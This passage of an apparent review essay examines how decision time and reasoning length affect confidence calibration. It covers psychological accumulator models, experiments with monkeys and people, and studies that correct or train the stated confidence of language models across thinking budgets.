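The two series move in opposite directions because they cover different sets of answers. Accuracy is an average over all the evidence states that occur at the deadline, and these states spread out over time. At time 1, 84% of them are within 2 of zero, so a state of 2 is better than most. At time 8, only 19% are, so a state of 2 is weak for that much time. A more typical state at time 8 is 6, which corresponds to 98% accuracy. Extra time improves answers in general, but the questions that still have little evidence after a long time are mostly hard ones.

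As on the first view, mean confidence should equal accuracy at every deadline, so it should rise as accuracy rises. But for any given state of the evidence, confidence should be lower the more time the model has taken.

### Someone who ignores the clock

Imagine a person who has always worked to a deadline of 1 and has learned from experience how often each evidence state turns out right. They then get longer deadlines but continue to use the same formula, $\Phi(|x|/\sqrt2)$. Their mean confidence at deadline $t$ is

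$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\!\sqrt{\frac{t^2+t}{2}} .$$

| Deadline | How often a state of 2 is right | Accuracy over all states | Mean confidence with the time-1 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 88% |
| 8 | 75% | 89% | 95% |

The person starts out perfectly calibrated and becomes overconfident by an average of four to six percentage points at the later deadlines, even though their answers are improving. Some errors are larger than the average. For a state of 2 at time 8, the person is 92% confident, but only 75% of such answers are right. For states far from zero, both formulas give nearly 100%, so ignoring the time does little harm.

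The overconfidence gap peaks at between five and six points around time 7 or 8, then falls below three points by time 100, because this kind of accumulator eventually gets nearly every question right. The opposite mistake, underconfidence, is worse at short deadlines. Someone who learned at a deadline of 8 and uses that formula at a deadline of 1 is 64% confident on average but 75% accurate.

A language model could make the first mistake if it based its confidence in an answer on the amount of support in its reasoning trace, without adjusting for the trace's length. Its overconfidence gap would then widen as its thinking budget grew, at least at first.

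### Chosen stops and collapsing bounds

The formula also works when the decision-maker chooses when to stop, as long as that choice depends only on the evidence and the time. If they always answer when the evidence reaches +2 or −2, it always favours their answer by 2. Answers at time 1 are therefore right 92% of the time, and answers at time 8 are right 75% of the time. With a single known difficulty, quick and slow answers were equally accurate.

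So slow answers are less accurate than quick ones when the person chooses when to stop, and more accurate when someone else sets the deadline. If we know only that an imposed deadline was 8, we should expect 89% accuracy. We can use the deadline to judge the answer to a particular question only if we also know the evidence reached by then. When the person chooses to stop at a fixed bound, we already know the evidence, so we can tell from the time alone which answers are less reliable.

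However, a fixed bound is no longer the best policy. *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* (Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung, 2023) explains why the bounds should move closer to zero over time, which psychologists call collapsing bounds. A person who has thought for a long time without reaching a bound is probably facing a hard question, on which further thought would add almost nothing, so they do better to answer at once on weaker evidence. If the bound has fallen from 2 to 1 by time 8, answers given then are right only 63% of the time. To keep answers 92% accurate whenever they are given, the bound would have to rise to 4.2 by time 8, and the person would spend most of their time on the questions they were least likely to solve.

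Collapsing bounds make the second view harder to test. With collapsing bounds, slow decisions would rest on less evidence, so people would be less confident in them even if they considered only the evidence and not the time taken. Experiments have given conflicting results about whether people's bounds actually collapse. In the data of Calder-Travis and colleagues, models with collapsing bounds fitted people's confidence about as well as models with fixed bounds.

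### Monkeys with a safe option

An animal can't report its confidence as a percentage, but it can show doubt by turning down a gamble. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys didn't control how long the dots stayed on the screen, which varied from 100 to 900 milliseconds. The share of dots moving together also varied. A right answer earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing. On a random half of trials, a third option appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared, offering a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. The monkeys couldn't tell in advance whether this option would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time.

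The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or the display was short. When they turned it down, they were right more often than on trials without that option, at almost every motion strength and duration. A monkey that judged only how difficult the display was would not have shown this improvement, so the monkeys must have had some sense of how well each decision had gone.

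Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing rates follow the accumulated evidence. When the rates were at an intermediate level, favouring neither direction strongly, the monkeys were more likely to take the safe option. Kiani and Shadlen modelled these choices with an accumulator in which the probability of being right depends on both the evidence state and the elapsed time. They fitted its three free parameters to the frequency of safe choices and the accuracy on trials without the safe option. The model predicted the monkeys' accuracy on trials where they turned down the safe option, with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

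This is good evidence that confidence and choice come from the same accumulated evidence, but weaker evidence that monkeys take elapsed time into account. A short display provides less evidence, so a monkey that ignored elapsed time would also choose the safe option more often after one.

### Adding time without adding evidence

Kiani and colleagues tested people's use of time more directly. In their first experiment, six people watched dots moving up or down and answered whenever they were ready by looking at one of two bars. Looking at the left end of either bar meant they were guessing, and the right end meant they were certain. A single eye movement gave both the answer and the confidence, which left no time to reconsider in between.

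All six people were less confident on slower trials when the motion was equally strong, and less confident on trials with weaker motion when response times were equal. The effect of time remained when Kiani and colleagues showed exactly the same dots repeatedly, and when they measured the motion actually present in each display. These checks matter because random dots vary even at a fixed strength, so the slower trials might have had less convincing motion.

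People were also more confident in quick errors than in slow ones, and five of the six were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong. Many theories that base confidence on the evidence alone predict the reverse of this second result, since strong motion should leave little support for the wrong answer. An observer who uses time would behave as these people did, because strong motion speeds up wrong answers as well as right ones. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports the same pattern in three people and no clear effect in another.

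These results are still correlational, so something other than time could have made the slow decisions both slow and uncertain. In a second experiment, Kiani and colleagues therefore lengthened some decisions directly. Five people did the same task, but on half of the trials with very weak or no overall motion, the display spent 160 milliseconds replaying the frames that had just appeared in reverse order. This roughly cancelled the evidence from those frames, so the decision could continue from about where it had stood before them, but with more time having passed. Nobody reported noticing anything unusual.

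The reversal lengthened decisions by an average of 223 milliseconds. It had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the pooled data were enough to detect a change of 4.5 percentage points. Confidence still fell in four of the five people, by about as much as a natural delay of the same length would have lowered it.

The cancellation was imperfect. Kiani and colleagues point out that random activity in the brain keeps building up while the display runs backwards, and accuracy did appear to drop slightly. They calculated how much such a drop should lower confidence, and in four of the five people confidence fell by more than that.

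The experiment is the best evidence that time itself affects human confidence. It also shows how time can mislead, because the experimenters caused the delay without making the question harder. Someone who followed the formula perfectly would have made the same mistake, because they would have seen slow progress without knowing its cause. A language model could make it too if something unrelated to difficulty, such as an instruction to write at length, made its reasoning longer.

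### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Yeung and Summerfield favour the idea that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. This offers a rival explanation of why slow decisions feel less certain, in which the time taken isn't used to calculate confidence. In the best-known version, a two-stage model that Pleskac and Busemeyer published in 2010, confidence depends on the total evidence at the end.

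Suppose the bounds are at ±2, the noise is 1, and processing continues for one unit of time after the choice. On an easy question with a drift of 1, the choice takes 1.9 units on average, and a person who chose correctly ends with an average evidence state of 3. On a harder question with a drift of 0.25, the choice takes 3.7 units and the average final state is 2.25. Quick choices therefore come with more evidence and more confidence, even though the person doesn't use the time taken to judge confidence.

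People use evidence that they process after choosing to judge how confident they are. Calder-Travis and colleagues asked 48 people which of two patches contained more dots on average, and then how confident they were. The number of dots in each patch changed every 50 milliseconds, so the researchers could work out which moments influenced the choice and which influenced confidence. When people could answer at any time, dots shown in roughly the last 300 milliseconds came too late to affect the choice, because the brain had not finished processing them. After allowing for response time, the researchers found that these late dots affected confidence more than the earlier ones did.

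Late evidence also explains an apparent conflict between experiments on errors. People are often less confident in their errors on easy tasks than on hard ones if they report confidence after choosing, but more confident if they report their choice and confidence together, as in the experiments of Kiani and colleagues. Calder-Travis and colleagues suggest that a person who uses both late evidence and time would produce both findings. With a delay, further evidence exposes the error, most clearly when the task is easy. Without a delay, the main difference is that errors on easy tasks are quicker, and people are more confident in quicker choices.

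But late evidence doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Pleskac and Busemeyer noticed that their model predicted a weaker link between time and confidence than they had observed, and Calder-Travis and colleagues found the same shortfall in a closely related model. The result with the reversed display is also hard to explain by late evidence. The reversal happened before the choice, on randomly picked trials, and the dots afterwards were as informative as on other trials. Late evidence should therefore have been equally strong with and without a reversal, yet confidence was lower after one.

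The single eye movement poses a further problem for the rival account because it leaves no gap between the choice and the confidence report. The account could explain this if people choose silently and keep gathering evidence before they move. Hellmann and colleagues fitted models with such a hidden period to an experiment in which 16 people used a joystick to report their choice and confidence at the same time. Among the models in which time did not affect confidence, the best-fitting one attributed 66% of the response time to gathering evidence after a silent choice. It left an average of about 10 milliseconds for everything else, including moving the joystick, which is far too short. When the model let time affect confidence, the hidden period shrank to 42% of the response time and the share for everything else rose from 1% to 25%.

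### How large a penalty people apply

To study how much weight people give to time as well as late evidence, Hellmann and colleagues reanalysed four sets of data in which people had judged the direction of moving dots, the tilt of striped patterns and the lengths of lines. They started from a model of confidence that added late evidence to a separate impression of how clearly the person could see the display, which is another clue to difficulty. They then divided this total by the accumulation time raised to a power $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0, time has no effect, and larger values mean a larger penalty for taking longer.

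Including time improved the fit in three of the four data sets, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. The support was very strong in two of the three and moderate in the other, which had only six participants. When Hellmann and colleagues made the same change to the simpler two-stage model, they found moderate support for it in two data sets and slight evidence against it in the others. They suspect that the effect of time is hard to detect with a model that leaves out the impression of visibility.

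In their first data set, response time and confidence were only weakly correlated, yet the model with a time penalty fitted the data best for all 16 people. A researcher who looked only at the correlation could have concluded that these people ignored time. People also don't need an accurate internal clock to take time into account, since the model's predictions barely changed when Hellmann and colleagues added moderate noise to its measure of time.

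Calder-Travis and colleagues could compare people's penalty with the right one because their experiment included both chosen and imposed stops. In half of the blocks, people answered when they were ready. In the other half, the dots disappeared at a time the computer picked to resemble that person's recent response times. The average difference between the two patches was the same on every trial, so the display was never systematically easier or harder.

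When people chose when to answer, their wrong answers were slower than their right ones, and they were less confident the longer they took. When the computer set the time, longer displays made people more accurate but did not change their confidence. This surprised the researchers, because earlier experiments that also imposed a time had found that confidence rose with time. It seems unlikely that people had made up their minds early and stopped watching, because their accuracy rose with longer displays and dots shown at different times before the end carried about equal weight.

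The researchers compared ten models of how people arrived at their confidence. The best one divided the evidence by a time penalty larger than the task justified. In that model, difficulty doesn't vary, so the correct penalty would have been zero. Under imposed stops, the oversized penalty cancelled the benefit of the extra evidence, which explains the flat confidence. A model with a correctly sized penalty came close to matching the fall in confidence under chosen stops, but it wrongly predicted a rise under imposed ones. The researchers estimate that models with a wrongly sized penalty best describe 82% of people.

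These people had little chance to learn the right penalty, because they saw only a total score after each block of 40 trials, never whether an individual answer was right. They may also have mistaken the constant changes in the number of dots for differences between trials. The analysis used only the order of each person's confidence ratings, so it can't show whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. It does show that their confidence didn't keep up with their accuracy when someone else gave them more time. The imaginary person who ignores the clock has the opposite problem, because their confidence rises too fast.

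All these experiments involve simple judgements that usually take a few seconds at most. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether the role of time extends to more complex decisions over longer periods, and long written reasoning is much further removed from these simple judgements. Even where the formula applies, its accuracy depends on the decision-maker's idea of how difficult the questions are. Someone who assumes $\sigma = 1$ will be 92% confident in a state of 2 at time 1. If the questions actually come from a harder set with $\sigma = 0.25$, only 69% of those answers will be right, and the person can't detect the mistake from the evidence or the time taken on any one question.

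## Third view: stated confidence needs correcting from outside

When a language model writes "95%", it generates that number the same way as the rest of its reply, and nothing guarantees that the number matches how much evidence the model has found. In the syllogism example, reasoning changed neither the wrong answer nor the stated confidence.

On the third view, developers learn what a model's "95%" means by counting how often the answers it gives with that confidence are right. They need a separate count for each thinking budget, because the accuracy of those answers can differ between 500 and 5,000 tokens of thinking. They can then use the counts to correct the model's stated confidence or train the model to state it more accurately.

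One reason for this view is that models may report their evidence inaccurately. A stronger reason is that even a model that reported its evidence perfectly could be very overconfident, and could become more so the longer it thought.

### Errors that more thinking repeats

In the accumulator models so far, only noise leads the decision-maker astray, and noise averages out. A persistent error, such as a misremembered formula, pushes every line of reasoning the same way. It can be represented by a constant $b$ added to the drift:

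$$dx = (v+b)\,dt + s\,dW .$$

The sign of $v$ still determines which answer is right, but the evidence now grows at the rate $v+b$. Suppose $b$ takes one random value per question, independent of $v$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the drift. If the decision-maker picks whichever answer the evidence favours at an imposed deadline, the method used for unknown difficulty gives

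$$\text{accuracy at deadline } t = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt t}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2 t}}\right).$$

Without persistent errors, the denominator was just $s$, and accuracy approached 100%. Now the fraction never reaches 1, so accuracy never reaches 75%.

Imagine a reader of this evidence who follows the second view exactly, allowing for both difficulty and time, but doesn't know about $b$. With $s=\sigma=1$, their mean confidence is

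$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\sqrt{\frac{2t^2+t}{t+1}} .$$

| Deadline | Accuracy | Mean confidence | How often an answer given 92% confidence is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 87% | 70% |
| 8 | 74% | 92% | 63% |

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the assumption that $b$ varies as much as $v$ is arbitrary. The gap here grows from under 9 points to 18 and keeps rising towards 25, whereas the overconfidence gap of someone who ignores how long they had to think eventually shrinks.

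A single correction would not be enough, as the last column shows. When the reader's formula gives a confidence of $\Phi(z)$, the true probability is $\Phi(z/\sqrt{2t+1})$, so the same 92% confidence needs a larger correction at a later deadline.

The reader needs an answer key to discover the problem, because the evidence depends only on the sum $v+b$. Without a key, a reader who looked back over many questions would find that evidence tended to grow faster than they had assumed, and would conclude that the questions were easier. Their mean confidence would then rise slightly, to 80%, 88% and 92% at the three deadlines. Once someone has used a key to measure the spread of $b$, a single formula works for every deadline, but only if the accumulator model is right. Counting right answers at each budget doesn't depend on the model.

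Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that models produce such errors by committing to an early guess, which the rest of the reasoning then supports.

### What the stated number reflects

Podolak and Verma ask whether a model can base its stated confidence on an internal sense of certainty or can only summarise the alternatives it has already written down. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With about 220 tokens of forced thinking, AUROC rose to 0.72.

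Drawing ten short answers to a question takes about as many tokens as thinking does, and the semantic entropy of those answers had an AUROC of 0.88. On questions of factual recall the two methods were closer, at 0.84 for stated confidence and 0.89 for semantic entropy. The comparison is imperfect because the two AUROCs come from different sets of answers. The short answers, which involved no reasoning, were right 37% of the time overall, compared with 55% for answers given after thinking.

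Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the spread of these predictions to measure uncertainty. After about 3,400 tokens of thinking, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the trace contains almost all of the confidence signal.

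However, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so the second model's confidence was equally useful but not the same. This test may also overstate how useful the second model's confidence is, because the prompt told it to include the correct answer among the candidates. When DeepSeek was wrong and had never mentioned the correct answer, this added an option to the list, which could have made the second model less certain on those questions.

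A model may also have an internal sense of certainty that it fails to put into words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the best evidence for such a sense. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They used its token probabilities to identify questions where it was more or less confident, and measured how its internal activity differed between the two groups. They then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. It declined 7.0% of questions when they boosted confidence most and 66.5% when they suppressed it most.

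So something inside the model works like confidence and affects what it does. Stated confidence is related to this internal state, since in all four models tested it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But the researchers describe both measures as "lossy" readouts of a richer internal state, and that state predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so even a model that reported it perfectly would need correcting. Gemma also answered without a reasoning trace, so the experiment doesn't show what stated confidence reflects after long thinking.

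A model may not have a single internal confidence to report. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive reasoning traces sounded, as rated by another model, with three estimates of internal confidence. These were based on hidden states, token probabilities, and how consistently the model wrote the same step when it tried again. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated attempts.

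Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason also changed how confident it sounded. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, although its internal confidence rose slightly on the two estimates reported. Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The study measured wording, not stated probabilities, but the two are connected. When Yoon and colleagues deleted phrases such as "maybe" from a model's reasoning traces, its stated confidence changed.

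The stated confidence often hardly varies. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every case, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy had risen towards the confidence they were already stating.

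### A correction curve for each budget

The simplest remedy corrects the stated confidence without changing the model. An evaluator runs the model at one thinking budget on questions with known answers, recording each stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The evaluator fits a curve that predicts the chance of a right answer from the stated confidence, checks it on new questions, and repeats the process at the next budget.

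Suppose a model answers 200 questions at each of two budgets and only ever states 95% or 80%.

| Budget | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 95% | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| 500 tokens | 80% | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| 4,000 tokens | 95% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 4,000 tokens | 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Before correction, expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.37 at the small budget and 0.16 at the large one. With a separate correction curve for each budget, ECE is zero on these answers, though it would be higher on new ones. A single curve fitted to all 400 answers would turn a stated confidence of 95% into 71% and 80% into 48%. These corrected values are too high for the small budget and too low for the large one, and ECE would be about 0.10 at both.

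If the model later states 90%, the table has no entry for it. Platt scaling fills such gaps with a smooth curve:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta ,$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $\hat p$ the corrected one. Fitting it to the table gives $\alpha=0.52$ and $\beta=-1.13$ at 500 tokens, and $\alpha=0.63$ and $\beta=-0.47$ at 4,000. A stated 90% then becomes 50% at the small budget and 71% at the large one. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a staircase that never goes down. If a higher stated confidence has lower accuracy than the one below it, the method merges the two.

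Temperature scaling keeps $\alpha$ but drops $\beta$, so it can never move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. This matters for weak models. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the questions right in one of Shen's tests and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. With 200 questions to fit each curve, Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of Shen's 22 cases, all except the one with the lowest initial ECE.

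Shen didn't vary the thinking budget. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the remedy, because it reports results before and after correction for each model at each effort level. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Averaged over the models, this share did not differ significantly between effort levels. Separate correction curves for each level may therefore sometimes be unnecessary, but finding out requires measurements at each level.

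A correction curve can't improve the ranking of answers within a budget. Shen proves that a curve that always rises leaves AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order. In the example, AUROC at the small budget is 0.60 both before and after correction. Isotonic regression can lose information by merging different confidences. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct values to about five.

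Using a separate correction curve for each thinking budget can change how answers from different budgets rank against each other. Stated confidences of 95% from the small budget and 80% from the large one both become 60%, and AUROC over all 400 answers rises from 0.61 to 0.67.

The Brier score shows how much uncertainty remains. If $\text{acc}(p)$ is the share of answers with stated confidence $p$ that are right, the score has two parts:

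$$\text{Brier} = \text{mean of } (p-\text{acc}(p))^2 \;+\; \text{mean of } \text{acc}(p)\,(1-\text{acc}(p)) .$$

A perfect correction removes only the first part. At the small budget in the example, the Brier score falls from 0.38 to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that correction often cut a version of calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but Brier scores stayed high. Correction helps more when miscalibration is the main problem. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained ones by at most 0.007.

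Curves also depend on the questions used to fit them. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on one of Shen's tests, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on the other. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) corrected token-based measures on mathematical questions and found that curves transferred unevenly between datasets and between models. A user may therefore need a labelled set for every combination of task and budget. Each set must be large enough to group the answers, since *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends at least ten in each group when replacing confidences with observed accuracy.

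### Training with a reward that scores confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on stated confidence too. With $c$ for correctness (1 or 0), their reward is

$$R = c-(p-c)^2 .$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the average reward is

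$$q-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 .$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to $p$ is $2(q-p)$, so the best confidence to state is exactly $q$. The average reward is then $q^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In theory, a model can therefore state its confidence honestly without losing accuracy.

This doesn't work with every measure of calibration. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, an honest 50% guess earns −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

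Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The resulting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after ordinary training. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the training reward accounted for most of the improvement in ECE. Without the analysis, ECE was 0.09, while adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

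On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still high. Replies in the main test averaged only about 250 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about thinking budgets of many thousands of tokens.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that training preserves accuracy in practice. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used the same reward on a version of Llama-8B already trained to reason. The model then got 52.1% of mathematics questions right, compared with 59.5% after ordinary training. The paper's alternative method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between that confidence and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy recovered to 56.7%, but ECE on unfamiliar kinds of question was still 0.19.

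A further problem is that a model can only learn from confidences it actually states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. If a model states 40% with probability $\pi$, the training signal for that number is proportional to

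$$\pi\,(u-J),$$

where $u$ is the average reward for stating 40% and $J$ the average over all the numbers the model might state. When $\pi$ is one in a thousand, the signal is tiny, even if 40% would be the right number. After training with the reward of Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still used only a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

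Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before this training to make the model use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 are right, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the targets average 0.6. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target value. This reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

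The reward is highest when stated confidence is accurate under the training conditions, so it doesn't ensure accuracy at every thinking budget. In the accumulator with persistent errors, a decision-maker trained only at a deadline of 1 would learn to state 79% for an evidence state of 2, but at a deadline of 8, answers given in that state are right 56% of the time. Finlay and colleagues' method for training confidence before thinking has the same limitation, because its target is the share of attempts that succeed at the training budget.

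Wang and colleagues tested several budgets after training. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition with a budget of 10,000 tokens, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.227 with the original reward and 0.110 after their extra stage. The extra stage lowered ECE at every budget they tried, but the remaining error would still need a correction curve.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that training with a 512-token budget and a reward based on the Brier score improved calibration but reduced accuracy on one of its tests. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the model on the same reasoning trace cut off at several points. The reward is higher when the model is more confident at the points from which it is more likely to reach the right answer. This teaches the model where in a trace to be more or less confident, but not how confident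 to be, so it could still be overconfident at every point.

All these rewards need an answer key. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids one by using agreement between a model's own answers as the training target. The method trains the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, which is not quite stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.137 to 0.038. Results for discrimination were mixed, and on the same questions the AUROC of a small DeepSeek model fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

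Agreement between attempts also can't reveal persistent errors. In the accumulator with persistent errors, repeated attempts at a question would agree almost every time if the budget were large enough, but a quarter of the agreed answers would be wrong. A model trained on that agreement would learn to state near-certainty in all the agreed answers, including the wrong ones.

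## Does a chain of thought gather evidence as accumulator models assume?

A person who watches moving dots for another second sees movement they haven't seen before. A language model that thinks about a mathematics problem for another thousand tokens still has only the question, what it learned in training and its own earlier text. Psychologists designed accumulator models for situations like the person's. The formulas behind the first two views carry over to a language model only if its reasoning has four features:

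- Each step adds evidence that earlier steps did not contain.
- Errors in different steps are partly independent, so they tend to average out.
- A running state sums up the evidence so far, and the answer depends on it.
- When the model chooses where to stop, it stops because of that state.

The third view doesn't need the analogy, because evaluators can count right answers at each thinking budget however the model reached them.

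### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, borrowed a task from psychology in which the correct way to add up evidence is known exactly. They showed a model one letter per conversation turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The basic version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. If the targets are A and B, the model can solve the task by keeping a count that starts at zero, rises by 1 for each A and falls by 1 for each B. The sign of the final count gives the answer. This resembles the coin example, but the question is about the letters themselves rather than the source that produced them, so a perfect count leaves no doubt.

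The seven models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token. The researchers made each model wait until the last letter and then answer twice from the same conversation, once directly and once after up to 4,096 tokens of thinking. In other versions, they changed the number of letters, the size of the lead or the share of irrelevant letters.

To measure how much each letter influenced the answer, they fitted the regression

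$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i + \varepsilon ,$$

where $y$ is how strongly the model's token scores favour one target over the other, and $x_i$ is 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether letter $i$ is the first target, the second or neither. The weight $w_i$ is the influence of position $i$. A model that counts properly gives every position the same weight.

Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters. The first letters had a little influence, and those in the middle had almost none. By the logarithmic score, the models' probabilities were about as good as always saying 50%, and slightly worse in most versions of the task. When the models thought before answering, letters in all positions had nearly equal influence, and the score improved at every sequence length and every size of lead.

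The reasoning traces suggest how this happened. In the examples Xue and colleagues examined, the model went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes counted again. Its final answer drew partly on those counts. Among the original letters, it still drew mainly on the first and last, as it did when answering directly. So the trace seems to supply a running total that direct answers lack. But Xue and colleagues didn't look for a total in the model's internal activity, so they can't rule out that the model already had one and that thinking only helped the model use it.

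The task is therefore good evidence that a chain of thought keeps a running state, but not that it gathers new evidence. All 40 letters were in the conversation before the thinking began. Thinking turned them into a usable total, and a recount could correct a mistake, but neither could supply more letters.

The length of the traces also differed from what an accumulator with bounds would produce. Such an accumulator decides slowly when the evidence is nearly balanced, but here the traces grew markedly with the number of letters and only weakly as the lead shrank. This is reasonable for counting, because even someone who stopped as soon as the result was certain would have to read about 37 of the 40 letters on average if the split were 22 to 18, and 34 if it were 24 to 16.

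Xue and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the uneven weights of direct answers. An accumulator that gradually loses old evidence would produce the same pattern as one that gives more weight to new evidence, and a process that isn't an accumulator could produce it too.

The researchers also tested whether practice would help. The models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without thinking, and learned after each game whether they had been right. Over the ten games, the models gave less probability to the right letter, but their choices became more concentrated on one option. This concentration is a kind of confidence, and it grew even though the models got no better at using the evidence. The researchers never asked the models to state their confidence.

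### Four buttons

Evidence sometimes does arrive bit by bit while a model is working. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then says which button is biased.

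Each red from a button multiplies that button's odds by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). Every button starts with a probability of 25%. Three reds from button A raise its probability to 66%, and a green after that cuts it to 28%.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, while the best possible strategy is right 68% of the time. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into a sampling loss, from pressing uninformative buttons, and an inference loss, from drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours seen.

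| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight reasoning models at high effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Raising the effort level from low to high reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. More thinking mainly helped the models combine the evidence they had. It helped them much less in choosing what evidence to get, even though one model, gpt-oss-20b, spent more tokens choosing buttons than making the final decision.

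Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of memory to each player's choices. When $\beta$ is positive, the player is forgetful, and the model multiplies evidence that is $k$ rounds old by $e^{-\beta k}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, evidence from five rounds ago counts only 37% as much as the latest result. When $\beta$ is negative, the player is stubborn and gives early evidence the most weight. When $\beta$ is zero, the player weights all evidence equally, as a perfect accumulator would. High effort usually moved language models' $\beta$ closer to zero and made their final choices follow the accumulated evidence more closely.

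These fits describe behaviour and don't prove the models keep such a memory. The fitted model predicted every player's new choices better than a baseline, but the baseline was weak because it used only how often that player made each choice.

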